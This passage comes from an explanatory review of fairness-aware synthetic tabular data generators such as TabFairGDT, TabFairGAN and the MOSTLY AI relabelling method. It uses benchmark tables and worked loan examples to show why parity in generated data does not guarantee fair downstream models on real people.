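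An average can also hide damage to a minority. If one group makes up 90% of the data, a generator with 95% recall for that group and 40% for the rest has an overall recall of 89.5%, the same as a generator with 89.5% recall for both. Calculating the score separately for each group reveals the difference, as Andrey and colleagues' census comparison did for Black men and women.

### Decision trees instead of neural networks

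Panagiotou and colleagues developed TabFairGDT, a generator that uses decision trees. A decision tree sorts records into small groups, called leaves, by asking a series of questions about their features. TabFairGDT builds each record one column at a time:

1. It draws the first column at random from the real values.
2. For each later feature, a tree trained on real data predicts that feature from the earlier ones. The synthetic record follows the tree to a leaf, and TabFairGDT draws a value from the real distribution in that leaf.
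3. It generates S from all the features in the same way.
4. It generates the outcome last, from a tree with some altered leaves.

To choose which leaves to alter, an algorithm estimates how reversing each leaf's prediction would change the parity gap and the accuracy. It picks the leaves that offer the largest reduction in the gap for the least loss of accuracy, until the estimated gap is gone. If a chosen leaf has a favourable-outcome rate of p, its new rate is:

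(1 − λ)p + λ(1 − p)

A rate of 80% becomes 62% at λ = 0.3 and 20% at λ = 1. The paper's example gives 0% at λ = 1, which doesn't follow from the formula.

TabFairGDT is meant to make only the outcome independent of S, so it leaves the proxies for S in the features. For two groups of equal size with Adult's outcome rates, the minimum loss of fidelity is therefore 0.030 nats, compared with at least 0.26 nats for full independence.

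Panagiotou and colleagues compared it with five other methods on six datasets. They trained a LightGBM classifier, which combines many decision trees, on each synthetic dataset and tested it on real records not used to train the generators. They set every adjustable fairness weight to its strongest setting. The table shows AUROC, followed by the parity gap in points.

| Dataset | Real data | TabFairGDT | TabFairGAN |
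|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.926 / 17.8 | 0.906 / 7.8 | 0.830 / 4.3 |
| Dutch census | 0.896 / 18.8 | 0.873 / 6.2 | 0.883 / 16.3 |
| Bank marketing | 0.931 / 3.8 | 0.919 / 2.5 | 0.716 / 7.1 |
| KDD census | 0.948 / 4.6 | 0.935 / 2.0 | 0.827 / 18.1 |
| Utah census | 0.889 / 19.6 | 0.870 / 12.8 | 0.840 / 8.6 |
| Alabama census | 0.857 / 11.1 | 0.844 / 6.6 | 0.822 / 2.5 |

TabFairGDT narrowed the gap on every dataset, by 48% on average, and lost less than 2% of AUROC. TabFairGAN widened the gap on the bank and KDD data, where favourable outcomes are rare.

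The paper reports that TabFairGAN widened the gap by 26% on average. It states that its averages exclude failures, but that figure matches the results only if TabFairGAN's failures on the bank and KDD data are included. On the other four datasets, TabFairGAN narrowed the gap by 56% and lost about 5% of AUROC, while TabFairGDT narrowed it by 50% and lost about 2%. TabFairGAN's slightly larger reduction therefore came with a greater loss of accuracy and a serious risk of failure. Even at its strongest setting, TabFairGDT left a gap of almost 8 points on Adult, so these results don't show how much accuracy would be lost by closing the gap completely.

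The difference in fidelity between TabFairGDT and TabFairGAN was clearer. TabFairGDT had a detection score of 0.54, near the ideal of 0.5, while TabFairGAN scored 0.83. Coverage was 0.82 for TabFairGDT and 0.57 for TabFairGAN. TabFairGDT took about 1 second, including training, to generate a table of 10,000 records and 10 features, while TabFairGAN took 72 seconds.

TabFairGAN and three of the other methods also generated records of female husbands and male wives, which Panagiotou and colleagues didn't find in the real data. TabFairGDT avoided such records because its fairness step changes only the outcome. Panagiotou and colleagues warn that these records could improve fairness scores by confusing the downstream classifier. In medical data, the equivalent would be a pregnant man or a woman with testicular cancer.

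### GANs against newer generators

GANs can lose much useful information even without a fairness penalty. *Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models* (Alattal, Draghi and colleagues, 2026) compared five generators on two healthcare datasets. Three were GANs (DECAF, CTGAN and CopulaGAN), of which the last two have no fairness term. The other two were TVAE, which compresses and reconstructs records, and BayesBoost, which uses a Bayesian network to model how each column depends on a few others and generates extra examples of under-represented patients.

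A random forest, another classifier that combines decision trees, reached up to 88% accuracy when trained on BayesBoost's data, but only 54% to 55% when trained on data from the GANs, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The deep generators often made predictions less fair too, especially for under-represented groups, although TVAE did better than the GANs. Alattal and colleagues used equalised odds and two other measures that compare predictions with real outcomes, so their fairness results are weak evidence about statistical parity.

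Panagiotou and colleagues write that diffusion models have outperformed CTGAN, an older GAN, and TVAE at generating tables. In Golob and colleagues' tests on the Adult dataset without fairness cuts, causal diffusion and TabPFN also had higher downstream AUROC than causal GANs.

None of these comparisons includes a GAN with a MINE penalty, so they don't measure how much fidelity or accuracy is lost to the penalty itself. They do suggest that a GAN is now a poor starting point if fidelity matters. A standard decision tree can't use the penalty directly, because its yes-or-no splits provide no gradient. A diffusion model could use it, and Ramachandranpillai and colleagues suggest extending their method to diffusion models.

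## Whether models trained on the cleaned data are fair to real people

Making the generated records W independent of the protected attribute S guarantees parity only for predictions about those records, but lenders and hospitals apply their models to real people, whose features still contain proxies for S.

Let h(x) be 1 if a trained model gives the favourable prediction to someone with features x, and 0 otherwise. If the model doesn't use S, its parity gap among real people is:

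parity gap = | Σ h(x) · [ p(x | S = 1) − p(x | S = 0) ] |

The sum runs over every combination of features, and both probabilities describe the real population, so the generator can't change them. It can only influence h. The gap therefore depends on which features the model learns to rely on, which I(W;S) doesn't measure.

### Perfect parity in the data, discrimination in use

*Beyond Privacy* (van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2023) gives an example in which S influences a feature that in turn influences the outcome. A publisher copies the real records but replaces S with a random value. The new data look fair, but models trained on them discriminate.

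Two groups of equal size apply for loans. In group A, 80% of applicants have a steady job, compared with 20% in group B. The lender approves 75% of applicants with a steady job and 25% of the others, whatever their group. After the publisher reassigns the group labels at random, half of each group has a steady job and half gets a loan, so I(W;S) is zero. But the link between jobs and loans hasn't changed, so a model trained on this data to predict the likelier outcome approves everyone with a steady job and rejects everyone else.

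| | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals in the real data | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Approvals in the synthetic data | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Model's approvals of synthetic applicants | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Model's approvals of real applicants | 80% | 20% | 60 |

The model's gap among real applicants is twice the gap in the lender's decisions. A model trained on the original data without the group column would make the same decisions, so the cleaning gained nothing over dropping that column. FairGAN's first baseline also assigns the protected attribute S at random. This is the easiest way to reach full independence, so a mutual-information penalty alone doesn't steer the generator towards anything more useful.

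A test on synthetic applicants would miss the problem completely. That is a concern for Bt-GAN, whose near-zero gaps may come from synthetic patients.

### When only the outcomes change

A generator could instead leave the features alone and change the outcomes. Suppose it lowers group A's approval rates by 15 points and raises group B's by 15 points:

| | With a steady job | Without one | Whole group |
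|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Group B | 90% | 40% | 50% |

The data again have perfect parity. In them, 66% of applicants with a steady job get a loan, compared with 34% of the others. A model trained on these data without the group as an input makes the same decisions as before, and the gap among real applicants is still 60 points.

Adding the group column doesn't help in this case, because every applicant with a steady job is still above the 50% threshold and everyone else is still below it. Equal average outcomes don't guarantee equal decisions, because a decision depends on whether a person is above the threshold.

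### TabFairGAN's parity penalty

*TabFairGAN* (Rajabi and Garibay, 2021) directly penalises the parity gap in the generated outcomes. It is a Wasserstein GAN, which replaces the discriminator with a critic C that gives each record a score that can be any real number. The critic learns to score real records higher than generated ones, and the difference in average scores approximates the earth mover's distance. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. The approximation works only if similar records get similar scores, so another term in the critic's loss penalises steep changes in score.

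In the first phase of training, the generator learns only to raise the critic's scores for its records. In the second phase its loss becomes:

L = −E[C(x,y,s)] − λ · ( E[y | s = 0] − E[y | s = 1] )

Here s = 0 marks the disadvantaged group, y = 1 is the favourable outcome and λ is the penalty weight. The generator lowers this loss by raising the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable outcomes relative to the other group's.

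Because the formula uses the signed difference, the generator can keep lowering the penalty term after the rates are equal by reversing the gap. Only the critic and the length of the second phase limit this reversal. Rajabi and Garibay set the penalty weight and the phase length separately for each dataset, using 5 epochs for the bank data and 30 for Adult and COMPAS.

The table shows results for a decision tree trained on the generated data and tested on real records, averaged over five runs. Gaps are in percentage points.

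| Dataset and protected attribute | Gap in real data | Gap in generated data | Gap in the tree's predictions | Accuracy with real training data | Accuracy with generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 19.5 | 0.9 | 8.2 | 81.6% | 77.3% |
| Bank marketing, age | 12.6 | 0.1 | 6.0 | 87.9% | 85.4% |
| COMPAS, ethnicity | 25.8 | 0.9 | 20.8 | 90.3% | 86.0% |
| Law school, race | 30.2 | 2.4 | 15.3 | 85.4% | 84.7% |

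On average, the penalty almost removed the gap from the data, but the gaps in the predictions of models trained on that data were much larger. Rajabi and Garibay attribute the COMPAS result to proxies. The column for each defendant's supervision level has a correlation of 0.757 with the risk score.

Results also varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. On COMPAS, the gap in the generated data had a mean of 0.9 points and a standard deviation of 10.2. With that much variation across five runs, some must have reversed the gap, so a single generated dataset could be far from parity in either direction.

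The gap in the data is also a poor guide to which method works better. Rajabi and Garibay compared TabFairGAN with an older technique that edits the features of real records so that the groups' distributions match. On the bank data, the older technique left a gap of 12.2 points in the records, but a decision tree trained on them had a gap of only 5.0 points. TabFairGAN's records had a gap of 0.1 points, but a tree trained on them had a gap of 6.0 points. The older technique reduced accuracy more on this dataset.

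### Later tests of TabFairGAN

*Fair Synthetic Data Does Not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models* (Eitan, Cavaglione and colleagues, 2022) reproduced some of these results and examined the full range of trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. Over most of that range, the generated data had a low parity gap, but a classifier trained on them was still unfair on real data. The exceptions were at the extremes, where a light penalty left the generated data unfair and a heavy one led the classifier to predict only the most frequent outcome.

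A classifier that predicts the same outcome for everyone has no parity gap, but it is useless. Accuracy doesn't always reveal this. On the Adult dataset, predicting a low income for everyone is about 76% accurate, close to the 77.3% that Rajabi and Garibay report for their decision tree. The tree's F1 score of 0.54 shows that it did identify some high earners.

In *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness*, Panagiotou, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024) found a worse trade-off. They trained XGBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees, without the sex column and tested it on real records from Adult. TabFairGAN's data reduced the gap from 17.8 to 12.3 points, but accuracy fell from 86.8% to 53.9%. On a set of 1,000 German credit records, the classifier trained on TabFairGAN's data had an AUROC of 0.501, no better than guessing.

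Keeping the real records and adding synthetic records of women until equal shares of women and men were high earners gave a better result on Adult. With a generator based on decision trees, the gap was 11.7 points and accuracy was 85.7%, but the difference in true positive rates between men and women grew from 5.9 to 10.9 points.

Rajabi and Garibay's own results on Adult were much better, but they used a single decision tree instead of XGBoost, and the settings may also have differed. A publisher usually doesn't know which model a user will train, so a good result with one classifier gives only limited reassurance.

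### Relabelling that carries over to real people

Synthetic data companies have sometimes promised more than this evidence supports. In 2021, Michael Platzer, a co-founder of MOSTLY AI, wrote that models trained on fair synthetic data "will be fair by design". Tech Brew's *Synthetic data can help create less biased data sets* (2022) quotes this claim and responds that it isn't necessarily true.

Two years later, Platzer and two colleagues at MOSTLY AI accepted that parity in the data isn't enough. Krchova, Platzer and Tiwald (2023), in *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data*, call data "naively fair" if the data satisfy parity but models trained on them don't. They aim for strong statistical parity, which requires equal rates of favourable predictions at every decision threshold. Their method has four steps:

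1. Generate ordinary synthetic data, including the original bias.
2. Train a classifier on these data to estimate each record's probability of a favourable outcome.
3. Adjust the disadvantaged group's probabilities so that their whole distribution approximately matches the other group's.
4. Draw new outcomes for the disadvantaged group from the adjusted probabilities.

Matching the whole distribution avoids the problem in the second loan example, where most of group B had a 40% chance of approval and stayed just below the threshold.

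Krchova and colleagues tested downstream models on held-out real records. They measured the gap at 101 thresholds and averaged the results.

| Dataset and model | Gap with real training data (points) | Gap at half strength | Gap at full strength | AUROC with real training data | AUROC at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, XGBoost | 19.8 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 0.929 | 0.889 |
| Dutch census, LightGBM | 28.8 | 14.0 | 1.9 | 0.914 | 0.864 |

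This method doesn't change the features, so the synthetic records contain about as much information about sex as ordinary synthetic data. FairGAN's naive baselines had the opposite result: their data had almost no link to sex, but models trained on it showed a large gap between the sexes when applied to real people. Low mutual information in the training data is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to achieve parity on real people.

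Krchova and colleagues state two conditions for success. The generator has to reproduce the real distribution, and the downstream model has to predict the outcome about as well as the generator does. There also seems to be a third condition, that the downstream model has S or strong proxies for it, because it has to learn labels that depend on group membership. Sex isn't one of the two columns that Krchova and colleagues say they removed from Adult, so their models probably used it. A lender that can't use sex in its decisions might not get the same result.

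Both sides of this dispute have commercial interests. MOSTLY AI sells synthetic data software. According to CTech, a technology news site, Eitan's three co-authors have been chief executive, chief technology officer and AI adviser at Fairgen, a start-up with a data-based approach to fairness.

### What a guarantee would require

No dataset can prevent someone from building an unfair model, such as one that accepts only men. Abroshan, Elliott and Khalili (2024), in *Imposing Fairness Constraints in Synthetic Data Generation*, therefore set a more modest goal: a user who wants an accurate model should end up with a fair one. They prove two bounds that together link the gap in the generated outcomes to the gap among real people.

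The bound for predictions on generated records is:

gap in predictions ≤ δ + ε · ( 1/P(S = 0) + 1/P(S = 1) )

Here δ is the gap in the generated outcomes and ε is the model's error rate on the generated data. For two equal groups, the right-hand side is δ + 4ε, although a tighter calculation gives δ + 2ε. Even the tighter version allows a model with a 15% error rate to have a 30-point gap after training on data with perfect parity.

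Applying the model to real people can widen the gap between groups, and the possible increase grows with the total variation distance between the real and generated distributions. For two equal groups whose sizes stay the same, the extra gap is at most twice that distance. In the first loan example, the distance is 0.3, so the bound is 60 percentage points, which equals the gap that occurred.

If the generated records are fully independent of S, this bound gives no useful protection, because twice the distance is at least as large as the biggest gap that any decision rule could produce among real people. Relabelling does better if the generator reproduces the features and groups accurately and changes only the outcomes. A model's gap on synthetic records will then be close to its gap on real ones, and a developer can measure the synthetic gap before anyone uses the model.

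DECAF offers a fairness guarantee for real people. But van Breugel and van der Schaar, who both worked on DECAF, caution that such a solution requires knowing where the model will be used, and that data publishers don't always know this.

A fairness guarantee for one outcome may not cover another. *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* notes that most fair generators focus on a single predefined task, but researchers could use one hospital table to predict death, length of stay or readmission. Abroshan and colleagues suggest adding a separate penalty for each outcome and protected attribute, but this works only for outcomes the publisher anticipates.

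Other researchers also treat the data as only part of the solution. *FairTabGen* (2025), which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate fair health records, applies further bias corrections before training a classifier. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) concludes that fair training data do not guarantee unbiased models and that reliable testing is crucial. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* warns that cleaned data can hide bias, because a model trained on them "may appear fair while operating in a biased world".

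### Synthetic health data can change a model's fairness

Even a generator with no fairness penalty can make downstream models more or less fair. In *Downstream Fairness Caveats with Synthetic Healthcare Data*, Bhanot, Baldini and colleagues (2022) used HealthGAN to make synthetic versions of two medical datasets. They trained random forests on the real and synthetic versions, tested them all on real patients, and repeated the experiment with ten splits of the data. They compared error rates between groups instead of using parity, because some diseases affect one group more than another.

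On the cardiovascular data, models trained on real records had nearly equal true positive rates for men and women. Models trained on synthetic records had a larger gap between the two rates and were less accurate. Both changes were small but statistically significant.

On MIMIC-III, which Bt-GAN also used, models trained on real records to predict death within 30 days favoured White patients. Training on synthetic data reduced this bias on average, but in some runs reversed it, so that the models favoured Black patients. HealthGAN had also cut the share of Black patients from 9.9% to 6.5%.

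In Bt-GAN's experiments, HealthGAN made three of four parity gaps much wider. The two studies used different outcomes and measures, so they don't necessarily conflict. But an unpredictable baseline makes it harder to tell how much a fairness penalty contributed.

Bhanot and colleagues also tried four standard methods for making classifiers fairer. All four significantly changed the average difference in error rates on the real MIMIC-III data, but only one did on the synthetic data. A method chosen on synthetic records may therefore work differently on real ones.

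Noise added for privacy can also make models unfair. *An Analysis of the Deployment of Models* (2021) reports that, for some datasets, models trained on the original data were fair but models trained on a differentially private synthetic version were not.

### Cleaning the data or constraining the classifier

Someone who controls the downstream model can correct its decisions directly. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene*, compared corrections at three stages, all with classifiers trained on differentially private synthetic data and tested on real records:

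| Stage | Example of a method tested |
|---|---|
| Before training | Reweighing, which gives some records more influence to offset the link between group and outcome |
| During training | Exponentiated gradient reduction, which minimises errors subject to a fairness constraint |
| After training | Reject option classification, which changes uncertain decisions near the threshold to reduce the gap |

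Angelozzi and Arcolezi's benchmark covered eight methods, three classifiers and four datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. They tested 12 levels of privacy and repeated each experiment 20 times. In their main analysis, the corrections lowered the parity gap by an average of 8.8 points and the difference in true positive rates by 11.9 points, but the difference in accuracy between groups grew by 2.0 points.

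Angelozzi and Arcolezi found that corrections applied after training gave the best results. They scored each result by its distance from perfect performance with no gap. The best correction after training beat the best one before training in 73% of comparisons and beat the best one during training in 79%. Its average advantage was a modest 0.02 to 0.03. The researchers suggest that corrections after training work well because they act directly on the predictions and don't have to learn from noisy data.

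In their main experiments, Angelozzi and Arcolezi used real records to calibrate the corrections made after training. Someone who receives only synthetic data couldn't do this, but the conclusions also held with differentially private calibration data.

These findings apply only partly to a GAN with a mutual-information penalty. The benchmark's generators, AIM and MST, are marginals-based models, not GANs, and they add noise for privacy without trying to remove bias. The study therefore shows how to correct a model trained on ordinary private synthetic data. It doesn't test whether this works better than building fairness into the generator, a comparison Angelozzi and Arcolezi leave to future work.

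The advantage of correcting a model's decisions could well carry over to GANs, since it doesn't depend on how the training data were made. But the correction can't restore information that the generator lost. Corrected models trained on data from MST remained much less accurate than corrected models trained on real data, even when the privacy noise was weak. A GAN that reproduces the data poorly could limit accuracy in a similar way.

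Learning Fair Representations, the method in the benchmark that most resembles a mutual-information penalty, transforms the training records to hide group membership while keeping information about the outcome. It often brought the parity gap among real people close to zero, but it substantially reduced accuracy. On COMPAS, the transformed data sometimes contained only one of the two outcomes, so the classifier couldn't be trained.
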